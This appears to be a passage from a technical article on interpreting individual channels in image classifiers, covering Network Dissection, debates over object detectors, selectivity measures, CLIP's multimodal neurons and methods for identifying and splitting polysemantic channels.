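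The usual measures of a channel's contribution do not show the role of a channel that is inactive on the image. If a channel responds to green and the image contains none, its activation is zero, so activation times gradient is also zero and ablating the channel changes nothing. To see its role, one has to use images that contain green or switch the channel on artificially.

Hesse and colleagues found signs of such inhibition in large networks. For each channel in the last layer of ResNet-50, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch that activated it least into a corner of each image. The mean activation fell from 0.18 to 0.03, but only to 0.16 with a random patch. The effect was statistically significant for 2,036 of the 2,048 channels. However, they averaged values before ReLU over the whole image, so part of the fall may come from very negative values under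 the patch itself, which a ReLU would have set to zero.

Their experiment with photographs of skin lesions shows more directly that a network can rely on the absence of a feature. They added a coloured patch to every benign training image, then trained the network in a way that discouraged it from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The network correctly classified 88 per cent of malignant lesions without patches, but only 17 per cent when they had patches, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. When the training discouraged this too, accuracy on malignant lesions with patches rose to 43 per cent.

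A dead channel, one that is zero on every image, can still matter in a network with skip connections, which carry a layer's values past later layers and add them to those layers' output. When Kobayashi and Shouno put random positive noise into ResNet34's 13 dead channels, the loss rose by 1.27, equivalent to dividing the probability of the correct class by about 3.6 on average. The same network without skip connections had two dead channels, and noise in them had no effect. Kobayashi and Shouno suspect that skip connections let later layers use these channels for other features. The later layers in ResNet34 depended on the dead channels staying at zero, even though a constant zero carries no information about the image.

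### What one blank map or a whole set of them supports

If a ReLU channel's stored values really are all zero for an image, every weighted sum was zero or negative. The image may still contain what the channel responds to, because something else may have suppressed the response. The channel may also still be useful, since one that responds to something rare should be blank most of the time. One well-known unit, for example, responds to butterflies and is zero on most images. A blank saliency map is even weaker evidence, because the activation may be high.

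If a channel's map is blank for every image in a dataset, the channel is dead on that dataset, and setting it to zero would not change the network's outputs on those images. If a channel is zero on N randomly chosen images, we can be 95 per cent confident that it responds to fewer than about 3/N of all images of that kind, or 6 in 100,000 when N is 50,000. The least active neuron that Li and colleagues found in their language model responded to about 1 token in 100,000, so it would have had a 60 per cent chance of looking dead in a random sample of 50,000 tokens. The 3/N limit does not apply to other kinds of image, so a channel that is dead on photographs may well respond to drawings or medical scans.

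## Whether channels detect particular objects

Researchers disagree about whether a channel that responds strongly to photographs of dogs should be called a dog detector. Some have counted hundreds of object detectors in a single layer, while others have found none in similar networks. They generally accept each other's activations but differ over how to measure selectivity (how far a unit's response separates one category from all others) and how selective a unit must be to count as a detector.

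### Naming what the strongest images share

Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained to recognise ImageNet's objects and the other to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, online workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, with the region that activated it highlighted. They named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit, and placed the theme in one of six groups, from simple colours and lines up to whole scenes. Each set also contained three images that the unit did not respond to, and workers had to reject these before they could submit an answer.

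If 50 of the 60 images fit the label "lamp", the unit's precision is 50/60, or 83 per cent. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer passed the study's threshold of 75 per cent. In the last pooling layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 channels responded to objects. Fifteen of these responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each of the six responding most strongly to a different type of lamp. The network had learned to pick out lamps even though its training labels named only scenes.

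The objects that channels detected were mostly those useful for identifying scenes. The number of channels that detected an object correlated more strongly with the number of scene classes the object was best at identifying (0.84) than with how often the object appeared (0.54). Zhou and colleagues also removed objects from photographs one by one for as long as the network still recognised the scene. In bedrooms, the bed remained in 87 per cent of cases.

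### Matching feature maps with labelled pixels

Human raters are slow, and a modern network has thousands of channels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the raters with a collection of images in which people had already labelled 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The concepts range from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each channel k, the method works as follows:

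1. Record the channel's activation at every position in every image, and set a threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these values exceed.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and keep the region M_k above the threshold.
3. Compare this region with the pixels L_c labelled with each concept c, using the intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|, summed over images

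The score is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

A threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose that the channel's region and the pixels labelled "bus" each cover 0.5 per cent of the dataset. The channel then scores 0.04 if only 7.7 per cent of its region lies on buses. That is about 15 times what chance would produce, so the channel's responses are associated with buses, but over nine-tenths of its strongest responses may lie elsewhere. But the enlarged maps are imprecise, so even a channel that responded only to buses would score well below 1. Bau and colleagues report that a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

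In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked the labels by showing raters 15 strongly activating images for each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They broke the results down by type of concept. The last two columns cover only the units that people could interpret, and give the share of labels that raters accepted as a good description.

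| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour, texture or material | Part | Object | Scene | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 100 | 0 | 22 | 4 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 110 | 13 | 109 | 15 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 100 | 17 | 127 | 14 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 43 | 16 | 114 | 21 | 91% | 71% |

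In deeper layers, more channels are labelled as detecting objects and fewer as detecting colours or textures. Even in conv5, raters rejected more than a quarter of the automatic labels. Some of the errors come from the fixed vocabulary, in which the best available match for a channel that people described as "horizontal lines" was "crosswalk". The method also keeps only the best label for each channel, so it can miss a second thing the channel responds to. One GoogLeNet channel responded to both jets and white ellipsoids.

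Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of four networks. Out of 256 channels, AlexNet had 49 detectors when trained on ImageNet and 81 when trained on scenes. ResNet had 858 and 774 for the same two training sets, out of 2,048 channels. The 858 detectors covered only 75 different objects, with dogs the most common, and the 774 covered 84. Randomly mixing AlexNet's channels cut the number of detected concepts by 80 per cent, so the matches aren't simply a result of comparing many channels with many concepts.

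The training task strongly influences what channels respond to. Networks trained without human labels, for example by reordering the pieces of an image, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, because it never received colour as input. When researchers retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, one channel that had responded to white dogs began responding to waterfalls, though about half of the channels kept their old label.

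A later version of the method uses a segmentation program instead of hand-labelled images, and highlights the top 1 per cent of values instead of the top 0.5 per cent. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The 512 channels of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the figures were 28, 25, 9 and 8. Some of these labels are probably wrong, because the segmentation program makes many mistakes, with an average IoU of 23 per cent on objects.

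They also tested one channel on new images. Channel 150 had an IoU of 9 per cent with aeroplanes, although the network was trained only to classify places, such as "airfield" and "hangar". On ImageNet photographs, a threshold on the channel's peak activation distinguished the two aeroplane classes from all others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of aeroplanes above the threshold and the share of other images below it, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

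### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. They found channels, which they call neurons, that respond to the same subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man's costume, comic-book drawings of him, real spiders and the written word "spider". A face channel in an older network, by comparison, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

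Goh and colleagues sampled 50 channels in the last convolutional layer and judged 76 per cent of them interpretable and 18 per cent polysemantic. They could not make sense of the other 6 per cent. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable channels could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent.

Goh and colleagues studied one channel in more detail by hand-labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90 per cent of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Donald Trump, including caricatures and campaign hats. At lower levels, it also responded to people he had worked with, such as Mike Pence. So the channel looks highly specific at the top of its range and much less so further down. They compare such channels to topics rather than objects.

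They also compare these channels to neurons in the human brain that seem to respond to one famous person, such as the actor Halle Berry. Feucht and Bau point out that the brain findings are contested and that one of the scientists behind them now has doubts. CLIP is also trained to connect pictures with words, so it is less surprising that a channel responds to both.

Many subjects have no channel of their own. OpenAI's summary *multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. But the researchers found no San Francisco channel, and suspect that the information is spread over many channels.

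### How selective the best units are

Apart from the aeroplane test and the hand-labelled images for the Trump channel, most of this evidence concerns strong responses and says little about what happens at ordinary levels of activation. To look at the whole range, one can treat a unit as a test for class A that comes out positive whenever its activation is above a threshold. Several measures then describe how good the test is:

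- **Precision** is the share of images above the threshold that belong to A.
- **Recall** is the share of A's images that are above the threshold.
- **Specificity** is the share of all other images that are below the threshold.
- **Informedness** is recall + specificity − 1. It is 0 for a unit that is no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one. Maximum informedness is its value at the best threshold.

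Class-conditional mean selectivity needs no threshold. If μ_A is the unit's mean activation on images of A and μ_other is its mean on the rest, it equals

(μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs?*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied these measures to over 5,000 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Two of the layers, fc6 and fc7, are fully connected, so their units are single neurons with no feature map.

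Neuron 1199 of fc6 looks like a monarch butterfly detector by two measures, but some monarchs activate it only weakly or not at all. Of its 60 strongest images, 59 show monarchs, a precision of 98 per cent, well above the 75 per cent that Zhou and colleagues required. Its class-conditional mean selectivity is 0.92. The dataset contains 1,241 monarchs, however, so the top 60 images include fewer than 5 per cent of them. The rest are spread over the neuron's whole activation range, and 72 monarchs don't activate it at all.

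The figure would also be 5 per cent for a flawless monarch detector, because its top 60 images could include only 60 of the 1,241 monarchs. We therefore can't use the top 60 images to distinguish a flawless unit from a mediocre one. The evidence against neuron 1199 comes from images outside the top 60. By Gale and colleagues' counts, it is active on about 94 per cent of monarchs, but also on about 17 per cent of other images.

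They also measured recall at perfect precision, with the threshold just high enough to exclude every image from other classes. The best neuron in the three layers, another that responds most strongly to monarchs, reached 8 per cent. At least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92 per cent of the monarch photographs did. This measure is very strict, because a single odd or mislabelled photograph among 720,000 can sharply lower a neuron's score.

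Class-conditional mean selectivity has the opposite problem of overstating selectivity. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons tested scored above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Most neurons in these layers are zero on most images, so the mean activation on other classes (μ_other) is tiny, and even a modest mean for the class being tested (μ_A) gives a high score. A neuron that responded to only one image in the dataset would get the maximum score of 1. One neuron scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", although the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was "orangutan".

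### Whether 99 per cent false alarms rules out a detector

Neuron 1199 has a maximum informedness of 0.82, and the best unit in the network, which also prefers monarchs, has 0.91. Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of the images above the thresholds that give these values are not monarchs, and that the corresponding figure is at least 96 per cent for every unit.

Most of this apparent failure comes from the rarity of monarchs, which make up 0.17 per cent of the images. The table shows what to expect from hypothetical units of different quality.

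| Recall | Specificity | Informedness | Other images among those above the threshold | The same, if half of all images were monarchs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 0.80 | 98.9% | 13.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 96.8% | 5.0% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.98 | 85.4% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.99 | 37.0% | 0.1% |

Even a unit with perfect recall would need a specificity above 99.8 per cent for most of the images above its threshold to be monarchs. Informedness also gives recall and specificity equal weight however rare the class is, so the threshold that maximises it is often so low that many images of other things exceed it.

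The figure is also slightly too high. If the best unit has an informedness of 0.91, at most 9 per cent of non-monarch images can be above its threshold. That is about 65,000 images against 1,241 monarchs, so at most 98.1 per cent of the images above the threshold are not monarchs. For neuron 1199, the 72 monarch images that do not activate it limit recall to 94.2 per cent, which puts the maximum at about 98.7 per cent. The paper calls these figures "false alarm rates", but it defines that term as the share of non-monarch images above the threshold, which would be at most 9 and 12 per cent.

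Anyone who concluded from such a response that an image shows a monarch would be wrong about 98 times out of 100 on this dataset. But this figure doesn't prove that the unit is a poor source of information about monarchs. Before we look at the unit, the odds that an image shows a monarch are about 1 to 580. A response above the threshold multiplies these odds by at least 7 for neuron 1199 and at least 11 for the best unit. Later layers combine thousands of units. If four units each multiplied the odds by 8 and their errors were independent, the odds would rise to about 7 to 1 in favour of a monarch. In a real network, the errors would not be entirely independent.

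### Dogs, buses and synthesised images

The monarch neurons are in fully connected layers, while the claims about object detectors mainly concern convolutional channels. In AlexNet's conv5, the highest precision for any channel was 0.77. But Gale and colleagues measured precision against ImageNet's classes, which include over a hundred breeds of dog. A channel that responded to all dogs and nothing else would have low precision for every breed, whereas the raters in the study by Zhou and colleagues could answer "dog".

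Gale and colleagues also synthesised 100 images for each of 3,299 units. They showed each unit's images as a panel to five or six people, who said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units where at least 80% said "yes" | Agreed object matches the most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
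| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

Fewer than 5 per cent of the units in the two hidden layers had images that people consistently saw as objects. Everyone saw dogs in the images for one conv5 channel, and its most activating photograph did show a dog, but its highest class-conditional mean selectivity was for "monitor".

Some of the other 95 per cent of units may still be interpretable, because the instructions told people to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. The test can also miss units that detect objects. Each output unit has learned to respond to one known class, yet about 40 per cent of them failed to reach 80 per cent agreement. Still, missed detections alone probably can't explain why only 4.3 per cent of conv5 units reached that level, compared with 59.3 per cent of output units.

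The most direct challenge to *Network Dissection* comes from Gale and colleagues. They took 49 channels in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that the method had labelled as bus detectors and ran them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the three bus classes. For every channel, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly came from other classes. The channel with the highest overlap score (IoU) for buses in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet had no bus images in its top 100, while a channel with a lower score had 58. A higher IoU therefore did not guarantee higher precision.

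The channels still responded to buses. One VGG-16 channel had a mean activation of 158 on bus images and 15 on the rest. Bus images made up 53 of its top 100, compared with 0.3 per cent of the dataset. Some of the other 47 may also contain buses, because each ImageNet photograph has only one label and a bus behind a traffic light could count as an error.

### What the word "detector" requires

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. At one extreme, "detector" could mean a unit that responds more strongly to every member of a class than to anything else. Researchers have found such units in small networks that model human short-term memory, but Gale and colleagues found none in AlexNet. They suggest that a weaker definition is reasonable, under which a unit must have more hits than misses and more hits than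 false alarms at some threshold. The monarch neurons fail this test as well, but the result depends on how common the class is in the dataset. With equal numbers of monarchs and other images, both neurons would pass easily.

Whether a channel counts as an object detector depends heavily on the chosen standard. The aeroplane channel's balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, which is lower than the monarch neurons' 0.82 and 0.91, though the classes and networks differ. Yet Bau and colleagues presented the aeroplane channel as a successful detector, while Gale and colleagues presented the monarch neurons as evidence that such networks have no detectors.

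The dispute is partly about what the neuron responds to. Gale and colleagues think that neuron 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. If that feature is an orange and black pattern, for example, "monarch" is the wrong name at any threshold. Precision and recall can't settle this, but a researcher could look at the non-monarch images that activate the neuron most strongly, or show the network the pattern without the butterfly.

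The choice of measure also depends on the inference. Precision matters when someone sees a strong response and wants to know what is in the image, while recall matters when they know the image contains a bus and want to predict whether the channel will respond. A channel can score high on one measure and low on the other.

### Which measures can tell a good label from a bad one

Researchers increasingly use programs to label units, and these labels need a score for how well they fit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a unit that responds to pets to illustrate the difficulty of scoring labels. In a dataset of six images, the unit is active on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

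| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" gets perfect precision although it is too broad, and "dog" gets perfect recall although it is too narrow. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for either. Their paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall" because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, whereas Gale and colleagues treat the activity as a prediction of the label.

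Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. They started with each unit's correct label where it was known, and otherwise with the best label available. In one test they randomly removed half of the images from the set carrying the label, and in the other they doubled the set by adding random images. Either change makes the label worse, so a useful measure should give it a lower score. The table shows the share of units whose score fell noticeably, averaged over several vision and language models.

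| Measure | Half the labels removed | Number of labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Informedness (rescaled) | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| Difference between mean activations | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five of the 18 measures tested passed clearly: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because they work poorly for rare concepts.

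Both sides of the dispute over detectors relied on measures that can fail to penalise a bad label. Precision among the strongest images can't fall when more images receive the label, so it never penalises a label for being too broad. Informedness can barely fall when a label is too narrow. Removing the label "monarch" from a random half of the monarchs would lower neuron 1199's informedness by only about 0.0007, because the 620 relabelled butterflies are few compared with the 720,000 other images. IoU penalises both kinds of bad label, but this only supports using it to compare labels, not calling every channel that scores above 0.04 a detector.

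Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how consistently each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, IoU 0.81 and precision 0.67. The researchers think correlation has an advantage because it uses the full range of activations instead of dividing them into high and low. It loses this advantage when half of the images are chosen because they activate the unit most strongly, a common way to save computation. Correlation then failed the test with doubled labels, because its score fell for only 60 per cent of units.

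Another popular approach is to have an image generator make pictures of the label and see whether they activate the unit. This doesn't require a labelled dataset, but it tends to favour labels that are too narrow. If the label is "dog" and the unit responds to all pets, the generated dogs will activate it just as strongly as they would a true dog unit. The comparison images may also contain unlabelled dogs.

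These scores all concern what activates a unit, but an automatic label can instead describe the unit's effect on the output. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* traces each neuron's influence through the later attention steps to the final representation, which CLIP shares between images and text. The influence mostly lies along a single direction, which a program describes with a small set of phrases. The phrases for a single neuron often named unrelated things, such as ships and cars, even though each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images.

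## Channels that respond to unrelated things

If half of a channel's strongest images show digital clocks and the other half show cauliflowers, its precision for clocks is 50 per cent. It would also be 50 per cent if the other half were a random assortment. Researchers have to look at how a channel's images group together to tell whether it has two clear meanings or none.

### Several pictures of one unit

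In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) grouped the images that activate a unit and synthesised one picture for each group. For each hidden unit in a close copy of AlexNet, they took the 1,000 images or patches, out of 50,000, that activated the unit most and sorted them into ten clusters according to the activations across the unit's layer. They started each visualisation from the blurred average of the 15 images nearest the cluster's centre instead of from random noise.

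For the output neurons, the clusters mostly showed different views of one thing. Those for the "bell pepper" neuron showed red, yellow and green peppers, and those for the "grocery store" neuron showed rows of produce and the front of a shop. Such a neuron is multifaceted, but few people would call it polysemantic.

Neurons in the fully connected hidden layers were harder to explain. The picture for one fc6 neuron resembled a turtle wearing a scuba diver's goggles. The 15 images that activated it most strongly included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, which suggested the label "something underwater". But the top 1,000 also included bells, human faces and trucks. When Nguyen and colleagues started from an average image of faces or cars, they still got the goggled turtle.

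The trucks may not mean much, because 1,000 images is a long way down the ranking. The image set had only 50 photographs of each class, so even a perfect detector for one class would have 950 other images in its top 1,000. The top images for the "ostrich" output neuron, for example, included clusters of leopards and lizards.

The best-known polysemantic channel is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). *Feature Visualization* had shown it responding to cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its synthesised images contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they conclude that it does not detect something cats and cars have in common.

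AISafety.info, a site that introduces AI safety to newcomers, explains how to test whether the channel detects a feature that cats and cars share. If the channel detected sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to the site, experiments of this kind found only cats and cars. This is evidence against sleekness, but cats and cars may share some other feature that nobody has thought of.

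Channel 55 may also be unusual for its layer. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* reports that channels responding to several unrelated things start to appear in layer 4d, but that in 4e the things a channel responds to usually still look similar.

Polysemantic channels make it much harder to work out how a network computes something. As Olah and colleagues point out, if a channel with five meanings feeds another channel with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

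### Why one heatmap or nine images may miss a second meaning

Saliency maps for channel 55 might highlight the face in a photograph of a cat and the bonnet in a photograph of a car. Both maps could be correct, but someone who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the channel also responds to something else. This becomes apparent only when we compare maps from different images.

Even then, the comparison may be inconclusive. Nguyen and colleagues used relevance propagation to make heatmaps of the goggled-turtle neuron for many of its images. The maps highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also those of a bell, human heads and car wheels. The neuron might respond to all these things separately, or to a round outline that vaguely resembles goggles. Nguyen and colleagues also tried DeconvNet, but its maps were too noisy to help. DeconvNet and some forms of relevance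 propagation can also produce similar outlines regardless of the neuron, so the outlines in these maps may come partly from the method.

A few top-activating images may not show everything a channel responds to. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel whose top nine images all showed dogs, although it also responded to flowers. The images synthesised for that channel partly showed the flowers. Suppose a channel responds equally strongly to dogs and flowers, but only 10 per cent of the images that excite it contain flowers. The chance that the top nine contain no flowers is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. For the top 50, it is 0.5 per cent. But if flowers excite the channel less than dogs do, even the top 100 may contain none.

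### Superposition and other causes

Olah and colleagues attribute polysemantic channels to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has channels by letting features share them. For example, a layer with two channels, A and B, can represent dogs, birds and cars if a dog raises A by 1, a bird raises B by 1, and a car raises both by 1. The next layer can then compute ReLU(A − B) for dogs, ReLU(B − A) for birds and ReLU(A + B − 1) for cars.

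| Image contains | A | B | Dog score | Bird score | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Dog and bird | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Channel A responds equally to a dog and a car, so it is polysemantic, but the next layer can still tell them apart by also using channel B. This fails when an image contains both a dog and a bird, because the scores then indicate a car and neither animal. If each of the three appears in 1 per cent of images, independently of the others, a dog and a bird appear together in 1 image in 10,000. Without superposition, the layer would have no room for cars and would miss them in 1 image in 100. If each appeared in half of all images, sharing channels would cause far more errors, because a dog and a bird would appear together in a quarter of images.

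Larger layers have much more room for this. A layer with n channels has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. AISafety.info notes that it is unclear whether real networks come close to this limit, since they also have to compute with the features they store.

A channel can also be polysemantic without superposition, if the features don't line up with the channels. Suppose channels A and B only have to represent dogs and cars. A dog raises A by 2 and B by 1, and a car raises A by 1 and B by 2. Both channels respond to both objects, but the next layer can compute (2A − B)/3 for dogs and (2B − A)/3 for cars. These scores are exact even when an image contains both.

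*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains polysemantic channels in ResNet-50 in this way, including one that responds to lipstick and wild boars. On this view, there is little reason to expect each channel to have its own meaning. The paper adds that functions such as GELU, which act on each channel separately, tend to align features with channels, though not completely.

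Chance may also play a part. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. The random initial weights had placed some neurons close to several features at once.

All these causes can produce the same pictures of a channel, so a polysemantic channel is not proof of superposition. Superposition differs from the other causes because its features interfere with each other. In the first example, a car gives A = 1 and B = 1, and so does a dog with a bird, so no calculation on A and B can distinguish them. In the second example, no information is lost. To establish that a layer uses superposition, researchers must therefore show that it holds more features than channels, or that features interfere when they occur together. Those who expect superposition often use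 sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity with more features than the layer has channels.

Olah and colleagues have evidence beyond pictures of single channels. In layer 4c of InceptionV1, they found a channel that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several channels that seem mainly to detect dogs. The network had therefore separated cars from dogs before it mixed them. This finding fits superposition, but it also fits the second example, because it doesn't show how many features the later layer holds.

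### Splitting channel 1660

Hesse and colleagues identified polysemantic channels from the connections that feed them. They started with the channels in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer that were relevant to at least two classes. A channel counted as relevant to a class if it supplied at least 3 per cent of the layer's contribution on at least 75 per cent of that class's training images. If all 2,048 channels contributed equally, each would supply about 0.05 per cent.

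A channel relevant to two classes may detect something the classes share, as with two breeds of dog. To check this, the contribution of each channel in the preceding layer to the candidate channel was calculated using activation times gradient. These contributions were averaged over the images of each class, and the two resulting lists were compared using cosine similarity.

Suppose three earlier channels respond to glowing digits, pale lumps and high contrast. If their contributions are (4, 0, 3) for clocks and (0, 4, 3) for cauliflowers, the similarity is 9/25, or 0.36. For two breeds of dog, the contributions might be (4, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 4), which gives 25/26, or 0.96.

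Hesse and colleagues call a channel polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5. They chose this threshold by hand after comparing the similarities with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Almost all pairs of classes below 0.5 were far apart in meaning. For channel 1660, the similarity between "digital clock" and "cauliflower" was 0.47, so a threshold of 0.45 would have excluded the channel.

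They then split each polysemantic channel by inserting an extra layer with three new channels in its place:

- The first lacks the connections that matter mainly for the second class.
- The second lacks the connections that matter mainly for the first class.
- The third has only the connections that don't belong mainly to either class. The network subtracts it, because the first two channels both include these connections.

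In the example, a clock gives 4 + 3 = 7 in the first new channel, 3 in the second and 3 in the third. The total is 7 + 3 − 3 = 7, the same as in the original channel, so the network's output doesn't change.

For channel 1660, the first new channel responded to clocks in validation images much as the original had, and barely responded to cauliflowers. The second did the reverse. The table gives the averages across all channels that met the definition, as percentages of the original channel's activation.

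| Images of | First new channel | Second new channel | Third new channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

A negative figure means the new channel slightly lowers the total. The near-zero values in the last column suggest the connections shared by both classes contributed little overall.

These results suggest that the two classes excite the channel through largely different connections. However, some separation was to be expected, because the method cuts connections according to how differently the two classes use them, and it sets the strictness of the cut to separate the classes as much as possible in the training images. Running the same procedure on channels with a similarity well above 0.5, such as those that respond to several breeds of dog, would show how far it separates the classes there.

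The published pictures of channel 1660 may also make its responses to clocks and cauliflowers look more balanced than they are. Hesse and colleagues chose six patches from the 16 images that activated the channel most strongly, three of clocks and three of cauliflowers. The synthesised image for the first new channel still shows faint cauliflower patterns, perhaps because the two new channels share some connections.

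This method can find a second meaning only if it matters to a second ImageNet class. For example, it would miss a channel that responded to both dogs and people's faces, because ImageNet has no class for faces.

### Clustering a channel's strongest images

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, also look at which earlier channels feed a channel (they call it a neuron), but they don't need class labels. For each channel in the same layer of ResNet-50, they took the 100 images that activated it most. They calculated how much each channel in the preceding layer contributed for each image, then used these contributions to group the images into two clusters. For channel 1929, one cluster showed lipstick and the other wild boars.

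They treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron and assign any new image to the nearest cluster. This leaves the network unchanged, which Hesse and colleagues see as a drawback because a virtual neuron has no activation of its own that feature visualisation could maximise.

Clustering by contributions worked better than the simpler method of clustering by the whole layer's activations. Channel 1028, for example, responds to vegetation on the horizon, but some of its images also contain boats and others aeroplanes. These differences affect the layer's activations. They have much less effect on the contributions, which include only what feeds channel 1028. To check the clusters, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered to the channel and measured how similar CLIP's representations of the crops were. Clustering by contributions gave more uniform clusters in all three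 ResNets they tested.

They also used CLIP to estimate how polysemantic each channel was. They sorted its cropped images into two clusters and subtracted the average distance within clusters from the average distance between them. A large difference suggests two distinct meanings. This measure can underestimate how polysemantic a channel with three meanings is, as with channel 1177, because its images don't divide neatly into two groups.

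*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also divides a channel's example images into two clusters, but it adds up the representations in each cluster and measures how much the two totals differ. In a user study, this measure performed better than one based on how much more uniform the images become after clustering. So how the clusters are compared affects which channels look polysemantic.

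*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) combines three scores. For each channel in the last two stages of ResNet-50, Gupta and Kumar took the 50 image patches that activated it most and grouped the patches' CLIP embeddings into two to five clusters. The scores measure how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the images' class labels, and how clearly a single phrase fits each cluster.

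They compared each score with its values on randomised data and converted the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three numbers, so it is high only when all three are high. A channel at chance level on all three would have an index of 0.125.

The index was higher in the last stage than in the one before it. Channel 1680, which had a high index, responded to columns and other vertical structures in about half of its patches and to foliage in the rest. Channel 1721 responded to dog faces and had a lower index, even though its patches formed small clusters by pose.

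The comparison for cluster separation has a problem, however. Gupta and Kumar randomised the data by rotating all of a channel's CLIP representations together. A rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged, so the clusters should be just as well separated afterwards. Yet they report that the separation score distinguished real channels from randomised ones perfectly, which the method as described can't explain. For the full index in the last stage, their table gives 0.987 but their text gives 0.599, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

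The ranking of channels also depends heavily on the settings. With 40 patches per channel instead of 50, the rank correlation with the original ranking was only about 0.42. With a different text model for matching phrases to clusters, the scores for how well a phrase fits had a correlation of 0.21 with the original scores.

Gupta and Kumar also tested the clusters in ten channels with a high index by replacing the image patch that activated each channel most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range. A patch from another cluster of the same channel, or from an unrelated channel, lowered it. Putting the same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image barely changed the activation at the original position.

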